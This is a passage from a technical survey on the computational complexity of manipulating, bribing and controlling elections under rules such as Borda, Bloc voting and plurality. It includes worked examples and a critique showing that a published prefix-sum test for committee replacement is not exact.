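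Bredereck and colleagues give a fast algorithm for this goal under Bloc voting. The manipulators can all mark the same names, because one who leaves out an intended winner must be marking somebody else, and switching that mark to the intended winner can't hurt. The algorithm then considers each candidate who could be the strongest to miss out, where strength is measured by the other voters' marks. In each case, everyone stronger keeps a seat, and the manipulators fill the remaining seats with the most valuable candidates their votes can lift above the one who misses out. With k seats, there are at most k + 1 cases to compare.

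If each voter has more or fewer marks than there are seats, the coalition may have to solve a knapsack problem. This problem is easy because each candidate can use at most one mark per manipulator, which keeps the numbers small.

The Mozart enthusiasts get nothing from two Beethoven pieces. Bredereck and colleagues think that maximizing the total is a reasonable goal if the members who gain can compensate the others, for instance with money. Otherwise the coalition might try to do as well as possible for its worst-off member. It would then elect the concerto and the better-liked Mozart piece, which gives the Mozart enthusiasts 6 each and the Beethoven enthusiasts 10. The symphony has a higher total than either Mozart piece, but once the concerto is elected, adding the symphony does nothing for the worst-off members. The coalition can no longer give each piece a value of its own, so it can't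 just choose the most valuable ones.

With this goal, the problem is NP-hard even if each manipulator only likes or dislikes each candidate. To see why, consider the committees from the second section, with Eve, Finn, Gus and Hana now competing for two seats. One manipulator likes only Eve and Finn, another only Finn and Gus, and a third only Gus and Hana. Three of the six possible pairs of winners include at least one candidate that each manipulator likes, and these are exactly the hitting sets. Bredereck and colleagues use the equivalent *Set Cover* problem, in which the sets and elements swap roles. They first prove hardness for a coalition that may choose freely among tied candidates, and then extend the result to manipulation under any tie-breaking rule. Because the candidates are level, the coalition cannot use the honest scores to choose between target sets.

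The problem becomes manageable when the coalition is small and its members rate candidates using only a few different values. For example, three manipulators who either like or dislike each candidate divide the candidates into at most eight types. Candidates of the same type are equally good for every manipulator, so when several are tied, the coalition only has to decide how many of each type to elect.

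## Replacing committee winners: fixed targets and the problem they leave

A coalition may care only how many committee members lose their seats, not who replaces them. Guo and colleagues study this goal for committees of the k candidates with the highest totals. They ask how many of the k winners a coalition of m voters can replace if it knows everyone else's votes. The *winners* are the candidates who would get seats on the honest votes alone, and the *outsiders* are the rest. Ties don't count as successes, so outsiders must finish strictly above the winners they displace.

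With one seat, this is the destructive problem from the previous section, and the colluders can solve it by testing each rival of the leader in turn. With more seats, the honest scores determine which outsiders to raise and which winners to lower, as Guo and colleagues say, so the colluders don't have to choose. But they still have to fill in their ballots, and under Borda this alone is NP-hard.

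### Why the targets are fixed

In the nine-voter Borda election, Ben has 20 points, Cleo 15, Ada 12 and Dan 7, so Ben and Cleo win a two-member committee. A colluder who ranks one outsider first and one winner last closes the gap between them by three points. The number of colluders needed to replace one member depends on the pair they pick:

| Goal | Gap in honest scores | Colluders needed |
|---|---|---|
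| Ada above Cleo | 3 | 2 |
| Ada above Ben | 8 | 3 |
| Dan above Cleo | 8 | 3 |
| Dan above Ben | 13 | 5 |

The easiest pair to reverse is the strongest outsider and the weakest winner. An exchange argument shows that the same holds for larger numbers. Suppose the colluders have ballots that replace j winners, so that j outsiders finish strictly above j winners. Suppose Dan is one of these outsiders and Ada, an outsider with a higher honest score, is not. The colluders can swap Ada and Dan on all their ballots. Ada then gets the points that Dan was getting, and she started with more, so she finishes at least as high as he did. Nobody else's total changes. The colluders can likewise swap a targeted winner with a weaker one who wasn't a target, and the weaker one will finish no higher than the stronger one did. After enough swaps, the j strongest outsiders all finish above the j weakest winners.

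The swaps may change Dan's place in the final order, but they can't reduce the number of replacements below j. If fewer than j outsiders had seats, more than k − j of the old winners would still have theirs, including at least one of the j weakest. All j targeted outsiders finished above that old winner, so they would have seats too, contradicting the assumption that fewer than j outsiders do.

The argument relies on each candidate's total being the sum of her points from every ballot. Under a positional scoring rule, those points depend only on her own place on the ballot, so swapping two names changes only those two candidates' totals. Under STV, the same swap could change who is eliminated first and where other ballots transfer.

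It also relies on a goal that counts only replacements. If the colluders would rather seat Dan than Ada, swapping the two names defeats their purpose. Guo and colleagues recognise this limit and treat replacing named winners with named outsiders as a separate problem. With one seat, this is the ordinary manipulation problem, which is NP-hard under Borda. They conjecture that replacing a whole committee with named outsiders is NP-hard for larger committees too.

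### Sharing out the top places

Once the targets are fixed, a second exchange argument simplifies the ballots. To replace j winners, every colluder can put the j targeted outsiders in the top j places and the j targeted winners in the bottom j. If another candidate holds one of the top places, swapping that candidate with a targeted outsider further down can only help. Similar swaps then move the targeted winners into the bottom places. The order of the candidates in between doesn't matter.

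This leaves the colluders with two tasks. They have to share out the top places so that every targeted outsider reaches some cutoff B, and share out the bottom places so that no targeted winner ends above B − 1. The tasks use different places on the ballot, so they have only the cutoff in common. A higher cutoff makes the first task harder and the second easier, so the cutoffs that work for both form an unbroken range, and binary search can find its ends.

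For the first task, Guo and colleagues use a *prefix-sum test*, which compares running totals. The most points any outsider needs can't exceed the total value of the coalition's first places. The two largest needs combined can't exceed the total value of its first and second places, and so on.

Suppose five colluders want to replace both Ben and Cleo in the nine-voter election. Their first places are worth 15 points, and their first and second places together are worth 25. With a cutoff of 21, Dan needs 14 points and Ada needs 9. Dan's 14 is within the 15 available, and the combined 23 is within the 25, so the needs pass the test. Four colluders can rank Dan first and Ada second, and the fifth can reverse that order, which takes Dan to 21 and Ada to 23. If all five rank Cleo third and Ben last, Cleo and Ben finish on 20 each.

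A cutoff of 22 also works if all five colluders rank Dan first and Ada second. A cutoff of 23 doesn't work, because Dan would need 16 more points and the colluders can give him at most 15. A cutoff of 20 doesn't work either, because Ben already has 20 points. Four colluders can't replace both winners, because Dan would get at most 19 points.

For rules whose points rise in equal steps of more than one, Guo and colleagues add a check on remainders. For example, if three ballots each give 8, 5 and 2 points to three candidates, every candidate's total is a multiple of 3. Under Borda the step is one point, so the check has no effect.

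If some ballots give the outsiders enough points, the needs must pass the prefix-sum test, so a failed test proves that the attack is impossible. Guo and colleagues wrongly claim the converse for Borda and for other rules with evenly spaced points. They say that if a list of totals uses up all the available points and passes the test, there are ballots that produce it exactly. If this were true, it would be easy to find the largest possible number of replacements, even with millions of candidates.

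### Totals that no ballots can produce

Totals can pass the test even when no ballots could produce them. Suppose a single ballot gives 3, 2 and 1 points to three candidates. Totals of 2, 2 and 2 pass because their running totals, 2, 4 and 6, never exceed the ballot's, which are 3, 5 and 6. But the ballot can't give all three candidates 2 points.

With a single colluder, there is an easy correct test. The colluder gives the best place to the outsider who needs the most points, the next place to the one with the next largest need, and so on, then checks each outsider separately. With two colluders there is no such simple repair, as the unsolvable Permutation Sum list from the Borda election shows. Suppose two ballots each give 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to six candidates, and the colluders want the totals 9, 9, 9, 5, 5 and 5. Every running total passes:

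| Number of candidates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest needs, added up | 9 | 18 | 27 | 32 | 37 | 42 |
| Best places, added up | 12 | 22 | 30 | 36 | 40 | 42 |

Yet no two ballots give these totals, because the list has no solution.

The obstacle is deciding which scores go to the same candidate, because Davies and colleagues prove that the colluders can always arrange the scores on ballots afterwards. Suppose two colluders each have six places to fill. Together they have twelve scores, two of each value from 1 to 6, and they give two to each candidate. However they pair the scores, they can sort them into two proper rankings without changing any candidate's total. The proof uses Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching, to show that they can pick one score from each candidate so that the picked scores all have different values. These scores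 make up the first ballot, and the remaining scores make up the second. With more colluders, they repeat the step.

The prefix-sum test is right about averages. Four ballots can give exactly twice the impossible totals:

| | Jack | Kim | Leo | Gus | Hana | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ballot | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second ballot | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Third ballot | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
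| Fourth ballot | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If two colluders could each split their vote into halves and fill in each half differently, the four half-ballots could produce totals of 9, 9, 9, 5, 5 and 5. Guo and colleagues correctly say that the test is exact for divisible ballots like these, but real voters have to cast whole ballots.

### A committee that two colluders can't replace

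These totals also arise in a complete election. Twelve candidates compete for six seats under Borda, so first place is worth 11 points and last place is worth 0. Thirty-one voters are honest, and two colluders want to replace the entire committee.

| Candidates | Honest score |
|---|---|
| Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eve and Finn | 176 each |
| Gus, Hana and Iris | 167 each |
| Jack, Kim and Leo | 163 each |

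The first six candidates are the winners. The colluders have no targets to choose, because all six winners have to fall and all six outsiders have to rise. They can't do it, for the following reasons:

1. The six winners take up six places on each ballot, and the six lowest places are worth 15 points. The two colluders therefore give the winners at least 30 points between them, so at least one winner gains five or more and finishes on 181 or higher.
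2. Every outsider has to finish above that winner, on at least 182. Gus, Hana and Iris need 15 points each, and Jack, Kim and Leo need 19 each.
3. These needs add up to 102. The top six places are worth 11, 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 points, which makes 51 on each ballot and 102 on both. Every outsider must therefore get exactly the number of points he or she needs.
4. Taking five points off each of these places leaves 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each outsider appears on two ballots, so the needs fall by ten, to 5, 5, 5, 9, 9 and 9. No two ballots can give those totals.

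The needs nevertheless pass the prefix-sum test. Their running totals are 19, 38, 57, 72, 87 and 102, and those of the places are 22, 42, 60, 76, 90 and 102. The colluders can also rank the six winners in opposite orders in the last six places, so that each winner gains exactly five points and finishes with 181. If the test were exact, the colluders could replace all six winners.

They can replace only five. Both rank Ada sixth and Leo seventh. They put the other five outsiders in the top five places, in opposite orders, so each of these outsiders gets 18 points. They put the other five winners in the bottom five places, also in opposite orders, so each of these winners gets four. The five outsiders finish on 181 or more and the five winners on 180, so the outsiders take those five seats and Ada keeps hers.

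A third colluder would be enough to replace her too. The first two could rank all six outsiders in opposite orders at the top and all six winners in opposite orders at the bottom. The third could rank Jack, Kim, Leo, Gus, Hana and Iris first, in that order. The lowest outsider would finish on 189, and no winner would finish above 186.

The honest scores also have to come from real ballots. One honest voter ranks the twelve candidates in alphabetical order, and the other 30 voters form 15 pairs. If the two voters in every pair ranked the candidates in opposite orders, each pair would give every candidate 11 points, and the totals would run from 176 for Ada to 165 for Leo.

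The pairs of voters from the Borda proof by Davies and colleagues can adjust these totals, because each pair in effect moves one point from one candidate to another.

Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eve and Finn need 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 more points to reach 176, a total of 15. Gus, Hana and Iris have 3, 2 and 1 points too many, and Jack, Kim and Leo have 4, 3 and 2 too many, also a total of 15. Fifteen pairs therefore produce exactly the scores in the table.

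### Turning any number puzzle into a committee

The same construction works for every Permutation Sum list. Suppose the list is X₁, …, Xₙ and adds up to n(n + 1). The election has n winners and n outsiders. For a suitable cutoff B, each winner has an honest score of B − n, and outsider number i has

B − 2(n − 1) − Xᵢ.

In the twelve-candidate election, n is 6 and B is 182. The reasoning is also the same:

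- The bottom n places are worth n − 1 down to 0. Two ballots give the n winners at least n(n − 1) points, an average of n − 1 each, so some winner finishes on at least B − 1.
- Every outsider therefore has to reach B, and outsider i needs 2(n − 1) + Xᵢ points to do so.
- The top n places are worth 2n − 1 down to n, which is the same as the numbers from n down to 1 with n − 1 added to each.
- The top places on two ballots are worth n(n + 1) + 2n(n − 1) points. The outsiders need exactly the same number, so nobody can get a point more than he or she needs.

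The colluders can therefore succeed only if two orders of the numbers from 1 to n have the sums X₁, …, Xₙ. If they exist, the colluders use these orders for the outsiders and rank the winners in opposite orders at the bottom, which leaves every winner on B − 1. The honest votes are also easy to construct, because n(n − 1) + 1 honest voters are enough for any list that passes the prefix-sum test, and a list that fails has no solution anyway.

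Since Permutation Sum is NP-complete, it is NP-complete to decide whether two colluders can replace an entire Borda committee. There is only one possible target set, so the colluders don't have to search through sets of candidates. They still have to arrange their points, which alone makes the problem hard. Guo and colleagues cite this problem as an example of fixed targets removing the source of hardness, but under Borda it is a counterexample.

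This also rules out a fast, exact version of the prefix-sum test unless P = NP, because such a test for two Borda ballots would solve Permutation Sum. The original test needs little more than sorting and adding, so a correct proof that it was exact would have proved that P = NP.

The construction also affects two conjectures in the same paper. One is about coalitions in which some ballots use points that rise in different steps. Guo and colleagues conjecture that the problem is easy below some small number of such ballots, possibly two, and NP-hard from that number up. But the Borda problem is already NP-hard when every ballot uses the same steps.

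The other conjecture covers the case where the colluders must name who replaces whom, but some committee members aren't targets. Guo and colleagues call these extra seats *slack* and suggest that, with enough of it, finding the smallest coalition that can make the replacements becomes easy. To test this, we can add any number of committee members whose scores are too high for anyone to overtake. The colluders put them in the middle of their ballots, which makes the top places worth more, so we lower the outsiders' honest scores to compensate. Two colluders can then replace the original n winners exactly when the Permutation Sum list has a solution, and one colluder never can. Finding the size of the smallest coalition therefore remains NP-hard however much slack there is. Unless P equals NP, both conjectures are false as stated.

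### The missing step in the proof

Guo and colleagues prove that the test is exact by dividing each ballot's points into layers, each of which gives a candidate at most one point. On a ballot that gives 3, 2 and 1 points, all three candidates receive one point, two of them receive a second, and one receives a third. These layers must *nest*, meaning that only a candidate who has a second point can receive a third. Without that condition, Gus and Hana could receive points from the second layer and Iris the point from the third, and all three would have two points.

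The proof relies on the Gale–Ryser theorem, which gives the conditions under which a grid of zeros and ones can have given row and column totals. The theorem guarantees layers of the right sizes whenever the running totals pass, but not that the layers nest. Guo and colleagues use a stronger version in which the layers do nest, and call it a standard consequence. The example of 2, 2 and 2 shows that this version is false for Borda.

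The same problem occurs with the totals 9, 9, 9, 5, 5 and 5. Layers of the right sizes can add up to these totals, but one way of building them gives a first "ballot" worth 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2 points and a second worth 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Neither is a ranking, because a ranking must give six different scores. Guo and colleagues' proposed procedure for writing out the colluders' ballots depends on the same step, so it can't produce them here either.

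The same problem arises with truncated Borda, which gives points only to the top few places and to which Guo and colleagues also apply their theorem. Suppose each of two ballots gives four candidates 2, 1, 0 and 0 points. Target totals of 3, 1, 1 and 1 pass the test, because their running totals of 3, 4, 5 and 6 never exceed 4, 6, 6 and 6. But the ballots can't produce these totals, because the candidate who needs 3 points can take only one of the two 2s, and the other 2 would go to a candidate who needs only 1 point.

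The test is exact when a ballot has only two levels of points, as under plurality, veto and k-approval. Each ballot then has a single layer above the lowest score, so there is nothing to nest. Suppose three colluders each have two approvals to give, and they want Gus to get three, Hana two and Iris one. They write out the names as often as needed:

Gus, Gus, Gus, Hana, Hana, Iris.

Then they deal the names out in turn. The first two colluders each approve Gus and Hana, and the third approves Gus and Iris. Nobody receives the same name twice, because each name appears at most three times and its copies are next to each other. This works for any totals that use up all the approvals and give no candidate more than one from each colluder, so fixing the targets makes the problem easy under these rules.

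Guo and colleagues posted their paper on 23 January 2026 and do not appear to have published a revised version.

### Why the experiments didn't show the error

Guo and colleagues compared their method with an exhaustive search on 1,200 random elections with at most seven candidates and two colluders. The elections used Borda, Borda with every score tripled, truncated Borda, plurality and a rule that gives 3, 2 or 1 points. Both methods gave the same maximum number of replacements in every election.

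These elections were too small to be a good check. With seven candidates, colluders can replace at most three winners, because either the committee or the group of outsiders has no more than three members. When two Borda ballots each give 3, 2 and 1 points to three candidates, only five lists of totals pass the test:

- 6, 4, 2
- 6, 3, 3
- 5, 5, 2
- 5, 4, 3
- 4, 4, 4

Two ballots can produce every one of them. This is also true if every place is worth a fixed number of extra points, so the prefix-sum test can't fail for two colluders in a Borda election this small.

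With one colluder, the running-total test can pass even when the colluder can't replace all the winners. Suppose there are six candidates and three seats, the winners have 17, 16 and 15 points, and the three outsiders have 14 each. Six honest voters can produce these scores. The leading winner can't finish below 17, so each outsider needs at least four more points to reach 18. The top three places on the colluder's ballot are worth 5, 4 and 3 points. The test passes because the running totals of the points needed (4, 8 and 12) never exceed those of the points available (5, 9 and 12). But the outsider ranked third gets only three points, so the colluder can replace only two of the three winners.

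An exhaustive search would expose the error in this election. But in Borda elections with one colluder and at most seven candidates, the test can go wrong only if three targeted outsiders or three targeted winners are tied at a specific distance from the cutoff. A random sample could easily contain no such election.

The larger experiments did not check the method against an exhaustive search. In one set, 1,000 honest voters ranked 500 candidates for 250 seats. Guo and colleagues drew the votes from the *Mallows model*, which scatters rankings around a common order, and varied how closely the voters agreed. Over most of the range, the number of winners the method counted as replaceable grew roughly in proportion to the size of the coalition. When the rankings were completely random, the number rose quickly to all 250 because the candidates' honest scores were close together.

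The experiments also applied the method to votes from Irish elections, the Glasgow city council and a survey of sushi preferences, with committees of at most ten members and coalitions of up to a fifth of the electorate. The estimated number of replacements was highest for the sushi votes.

Another experiment compared the prefix-sum method with two simpler ones in elections with 400 candidates and 200 seats. The greedy method repeatedly gives the best available scores to the strongest outsider still short of a seat. The rounding method solves a version with divisible ballots, then rounds the result to whole ballots. With the largest coalitions, about 40 per cent as large as the honest electorate, the greedy method replaced fewer than ten winners and the rounding method about 40. The prefix-sum method replaced roughly twice as many as the rounding method.

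This comparison is uneven because the two simpler methods produce actual ballots, while passing the prefix-sum test doesn't guarantee that suitable ballots exist. Some of the gap could therefore be replacements that no coalition can achieve. That probably isn't a large part of it, because hundreds of ballots can come much closer to any average than two can, just as four ballots could produce totals that two could not.

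Guo and colleagues also report that, with a billion candidates, calculating how many winners the colluders could replace took under 28 seconds. Most of that time was spent reading the scores, and the size of the coalition made almost no difference. The timing doesn't include writing the colluders' ballots, which can be NP-hard.

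## What happens when candidates or voters are few

When voters have equal weights, the hardness proofs so far all let the number of candidates grow without limit. With only a few candidates, an attacker can try everything:

| Candidates | Sets of candidates | Possible ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | About a million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 8 × 10⁴⁷ |

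An organiser with ten candidates has 1,024 sets to check, or 512 if she must keep Cleo. With 40 candidates she has about 10¹², which a computer checking a million sets a second would finish in about 13 days. A lone manipulator has too many ballots to check at a smaller number of candidates, because there are more possible ballots than sets. She can check them all for ten candidates, but not for twenty.

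Straight after their hardness proof, Bartholdi and colleagues note that if there are few enough candidates, a manipulator can count the votes once for each possible ballot under any rule that is quick to count. They add that the effort is polynomial only "strictly speaking". Lin (2010), in *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, applies the same reasoning to organisers. If the total number of candidates, including those who might be added, is constant, so is the number of sets of candidates they could add or delete.

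### Counting ballots instead of voters

A coalition of equally weighted manipulators only has to decide how many of them cast each ballot. With 100 manipulators, there are about 97 million combinations to check for three candidates and about 5 × 10²⁴ for four. With n manipulators, the number of combinations grows as n⁵ for three candidates, n²³ for four and n¹¹⁹ for five. Each is polynomial in n, but the exponent depends on the number of candidates.

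Bribery has the same problem. Lin describes a method that groups voters with identical ballots. The briber decides how many voters to buy from each group, starting with the cheapest, and how many to move into each group. With m candidates and n voters, there are at most (n + 1)^(2m!) plans to check. For three candidates and 100 voters, this limit is about 10²⁴.

*Integer programming* avoids the long list of combinations. An integer program is a set of linear conditions on unknown whole numbers, and the task is to find numbers that meet all of them. Suppose 900 honest voters give Cleo 810 Borda points, Ada 930 and Ben 960. A hundred manipulators rank Cleo first, which takes her to 1,010. If a of them rank Ada second and b rank Ben second, Cleo wins outright when:

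- a + b = 100
- 930 + a < 1,010
- 960 + b < 1,010

Any value of a from 51 to 79 works. If every number of voters were a million times larger, the program would have the same unknowns and conditions, but the numbers in it would be longer. In general there is one unknown for each possible ballot, so the number of unknowns depends only on the number of candidates.

In 1983 Hendrik Lenstra found a method whose running time is exponential only in the number of unknowns. The conditions define a region in a space with one dimension for each unknown. If the region is wide in every direction, it must contain a point whose coordinates are all whole numbers. If it is narrow in some direction, only a limited number of parallel slices can contain such a point. Each slice has one dimension fewer, and the method searches it in the same way.

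Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, applied this to an attacker who can at once add and delete candidates, add and delete voters, and bribe some of the remaining voters. Their algorithm goes through all 2^(m − 1) sets of candidates that include the beneficiary. For each set that the attacker is allowed to create, it writes an integer program whose unknowns are how many voters with each ballot to add, how many to delete, and how many to move to each other ballot. Maximin requires more programs because a candidate's score depends on which opponent is her toughest. For each set, the algorithm writes a separate program for every way of assigning a toughest opponent to each candidate, of which there are at most m^m.

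The running time is some function of m multiplied by a polynomial in the input size, whose degree doesn't depend on m. A problem with such an algorithm is *fixed-parameter tractable*, and here the parameter is m, the number of candidates. The function of m can still be very large. With five candidates there are 120 possible ballots, and the program has 14,640 unknowns. Faliszewski and colleagues warn that their algorithm would be difficult to use in practice and recommend that a real attacker design one for the particular problem.

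Later work reduced the number of unknowns. Under a positional scoring rule, a coalition only needs to decide how many manipulators put each candidate in each place. For ten candidates this takes 100 unknowns instead of 3,628,800. Hall's marriage theorem guarantees that the coalition can then write out proper ballots, as it did for two Borda manipulators. In 2013 Yongjie Yang and Jiong Guo used integer programming to obtain a running-time bound of 2^(9m² log m) for Borda, ignoring polynomial factors. For ten candidates that is still about 10⁹⁰⁰, but this is a worst-case bound, and programs often finish much sooner. In 2017 Dušan Knop, Martin Koutecký and Matthias Mnich gave algorithms for many kinds of bribery that reduced the running time from doubly exponential to exponential in a fixed power of m.

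Walsh (2011) reports in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* that most voting rules are easy to manipulate when the number of candidates is bounded and votes have equal weight. This fits the explanation by Guo and colleagues but gives it no special support, because having few candidates also limits the ways to arrange points. The nine-candidate Borda election built from Permutation Sum has 362,880 possible ballots, so two manipulators have about 66 billion pairs to check, which a computer can do. Only splitting weights remains hard, and because of it, manipulation by a weighted coalition can be NP-hard with just three candidates.

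### A small limit on changes

An organiser may face a large field of candidates but be allowed to add or delete only a few. With 1,000 candidates, she has about 8 × 10¹² sets of five and 3 × 10²³ sets of ten to choose from. An algorithm that took 2^k × m steps, where k is the number of changes and m is the number of candidates, would need only 32,000 steps for five changes and about a million for ten. Such an algorithm probably doesn't exist for many control problems.

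The evidence comes from two problems about networks: finding k people who are all friends with one another, and Dominating Set. Researchers have long looked for fixed-parameter algorithms for both, with k as the parameter, and have found none. A problem is *W[1]-hard* if the friends problem translates into it so that the new parameter depends only on k, not on the size of the network. It is *W[2]-hard* if Dominating Set, which is probably harder, translates into it in the same way.

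Two constructions from the section on adding and deleting candidates preserve the parameter. In the Hitting Set election, the limit on added candidates and the limit on the size of the hitting set are both k. Dominating Set is a special case of Hitting Set, so adding candidates under plurality is W[2]-hard. For deletion, we can adapt the election built from Minimum k-Union by making each committee a pair of friends. If Cleo needs k(k − 1)/2 of the committees' votes, k deletions are enough only if the k deleted people are all friends with one another, so deleting candidates under plurality is W[1]-hard.

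Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*, proved that the corresponding problems for Borda are W[2]-hard. Their construction for adding candidates is short enough to check by hand. Suppose six villages stand in a row along a road, and each needs a clinic of its own or one next door. Clinics in villages 2 and 5 are enough. In the matching election, Cleo faces six rivals, one from each village, and the organiser may add two of six newcomers, also one from each village. Each village has two voters:

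- The first ranks the other five villages' rivals on top, then Cleo, then the newcomers from this village and the villages next door, then this village's rival, then the remaining newcomers.
- The second ranks this village's rival first, then Cleo, then the other five rivals in reverse order, then all the newcomers.

Without newcomers, Cleo and her rivals all have 36 points. Every voter ranks Cleo above every newcomer, so each newcomer adds 12 points to her score. Each newcomer adds 11 points to the score of any rival from the same village or a neighbouring one, and 12 to every other rival's. If the organiser adds the newcomers from villages 2 and 5, Cleo finishes on 60 and all her rivals on 59. If the organiser instead adds those from villages 2 and 4, the rival from village 6 also reaches 60 and ties with Cleo.

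Deleting voters under Borda is also W[2]-hard. But Zhou and colleagues found that if each voter ranks at most t candidates, adding or deleting voters is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter combines t with the number of changes. They also found that adding or deleting candidates remains W[2]-hard even when t is 2.

### Ten voters and hundreds of candidates

A hiring committee may have ten members and hundreds of applicants, and its members may know one another well enough to predict how everyone will vote. *Elections with Few Voters* examines whether having so few voters makes it easier to manipulate the result by adding or removing applicants. The table gives the results with the number of voters as the parameter. A tie for first place counts as a win.

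| Rule | Adding candidates to make Cleo win | Deleting candidates to make Cleo win | Adding or deleting candidates to stop Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | W[1]-hard | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Veto | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| k-approval (k at least 2) | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Maximin | NP-hard with 10 voters | Polynomial | Polynomial |
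| Borda | NP-hard with 10 voters | NP-hard with 10 voters | Polynomial |
| Copeland | NP-hard with 20 voters | NP-hard with 26 voters | Polynomial |

Under plurality, the algorithm for deleting candidates starts by guessing which voters will end up voting for Cleo. For each guess, the organiser does the following:

1. She deletes every candidate whom any of these voters ranks above Cleo.
2. She deletes any candidate who has more votes than there are voters in the guessed group, and repeats this until nobody does.
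3. She checks whether she has stayed within her limit.

The second step never deletes anyone unnecessarily. Deleting other candidates can't take votes away from someone who remains, so a candidate with too many votes must be deleted. In the nine-voter election from the first section, suppose the organiser guesses that only Cleo's own three supporters will vote for her. Ada has four votes, so the organiser deletes her. Her votes pass to Ben, who then has six and must be deleted too. Cleo ends up with seven votes after two deletions. Ten voters form only 1,024 groups to try, even if 300 applicants could form about 10⁹⁰ sets. Once the organiser has made a guess, the votes determine the target set.

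This algorithm doesn't work for veto. A candidate with too few vetoes is a threat to Cleo, but the organiser can either delete him or delete the candidates below him on some ballots so that he receives those vetoes instead. The guess therefore no longer determines which candidates the organiser must delete.

Adding candidates under plurality is hard because the newcomers must not win either. The proof translates a version of the friends problem in which we must choose one person from each of h departments so that all h are friends. The organiser may add one newcomer for any person and two for any friendship, up to h² in all. Ada and Cleo each have h loyal voters, and another h³ voters choose Ada unless a newcomer they prefer is standing. Cleo can never have more than h votes, so Ada must lose all h³ of these voters, and no newcomer may take more than h of them. This requires h² newcomers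 who take exactly h voters each. The ballots are designed so that this happens only if the newcomers stand for h mutual friends and all the friendships between them. The number of voters depends only on h, so ten departments require 1,020 voters regardless of how many people work in them.

If the organiser only wants to stop Ada from winning, it doesn't matter how many votes the newcomers take. She can choose a rival to overtake Ada, then group the newcomers by which voters rank them above everyone already standing. With ten voters there are at most 1,024 groups, and newcomers in the same group have the same effect on Ada and the rival, so the organiser needs to consider only one from each group.

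The W[1]-hard problems in the table can still be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of voters. Under plurality, the organiser can try every combination of votes and check what each would require. With 300 candidates, there are 27 million combinations for three voters and about 6 × 10²⁴ for ten.

Borda's problems, by contrast, are NP-hard even with only ten voters. The proof uses networks in which every point has exactly three links. Suppose a museum has nine corridors and six junctions, with three corridors meeting at each junction. It wants a guard at at least one end of every corridor, and four guards are enough. The corresponding election has a candidate for each corridor and each junction, plus Cleo and Dan. Cleo has 81 points, Dan has 79, each corridor candidate has 82 and each junction candidate has 77.

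A theorem by Vizing lets us sort the corridors into four groups so that no two corridors in a group meet. Each group has two voters, whose rankings are opposites except that both rank each corridor in the group above the junctions at its two ends. Two more voters bring the total to ten. If the organiser deletes a junction, Cleo loses five points, but the three corridors that meet there lose six each. Cleo starts one point behind every corridor, so for Cleo to catch up, the organiser must delete a junction from at least one end of each corridor. Deleting the four guarded junctions leaves Cleo on 61 and every corridor on 60 or 61.

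The search over sets of candidates therefore remains even when there are few voters. Arranging points also remains hard, since Betzler and colleagues proved that manipulating Borda is NP-complete with only five ballots.

The organiser's problem can be NP-hard even with one voter if candidates have to be deleted in bundles. For example, a committee that rejects an applicant for having too few publications may also have to reject everyone with fewer. If the only voter's first choice wins, the organiser must remove everyone she ranks above Cleo. Her ballot therefore fixes the targets, but the organiser still has to search for a small number of bundles that together contain them, which is the Set Cover problem. *Elections with Few Voters* uses this to prove NP-hardness under every rule that elects a candidate whom all the voters rank first.

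### Voters on a line

The first section described *single-peaked* preferences, where the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter's preference declines on either side of their favourite. Walsh notes that some of the complexity barriers to manipulation disappear when votes are single-peaked. Piotr Faliszewski, Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe showed in 2009 that such preferences also make it computationally easy to control plurality elections by adding or deleting candidates.

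Suppose Dan, Ada, Cleo, Ben and Eve stand in that order from left to right and are the first choices of 3, 6, 4, 5 and 4 voters. If the organiser deletes Ada, her votes can go only to Dan or Cleo, the nearest candidates on either side. If they divide equally, Cleo wins with seven votes to Dan's six, while Ben and Eve still have five and four. A voter who prefers Cleo to the nearest remaining candidate on Cleo's left also prefers her to everyone further left, and the same holds on the right. Cleo's total is therefore the number of voters who prefer her to both of her nearest remaining neighbours.

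The organiser can use this to work outwards from Cleo on each side of the line. She first tries each possible choice of surviving neighbours for Cleo, which fixes Cleo's total. For each possible pair of neighbouring survivors further out, she records the fewest deletions needed to reach that pair while keeping everyone between the pair and Cleo below Cleo's total. She then tries each possible next survivor, which settles the total of the pair's outer candidate, because nothing further out can change it. This takes at most about m⁵ steps, or 100 million for 40 candidates, compared with 10¹² sets. To add candidates instead, she uses the same method but keeps everyone who is already standing. There are as many sets of candidates as before, but the overlapping choices that made Hitting Set hard can't arise, because each survivor affects only the candidates next to them.

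Some hardness proofs that rely on splitting weights also fail when votes are single-peaked along a line. With three candidates, nobody can rank the middle one last, so under veto she has no vetoes and always wins or ties. Under Borda, suppose the manipulators want Cleo to win and she is in the middle. She gets at least one point from every honest voter, and each voter gives out three points, so Ada and Ben can't both be ahead of her. The manipulators can rank Cleo first and the weaker rival second, without dividing their weights. If Cleo is at one end, they all rank her first and the middle candidate second. Yang and Guo showed in 2013 that two equally weighted Borda manipulators can find their ballots in polynomial time when votes are single-peaked, however many candidates there are.

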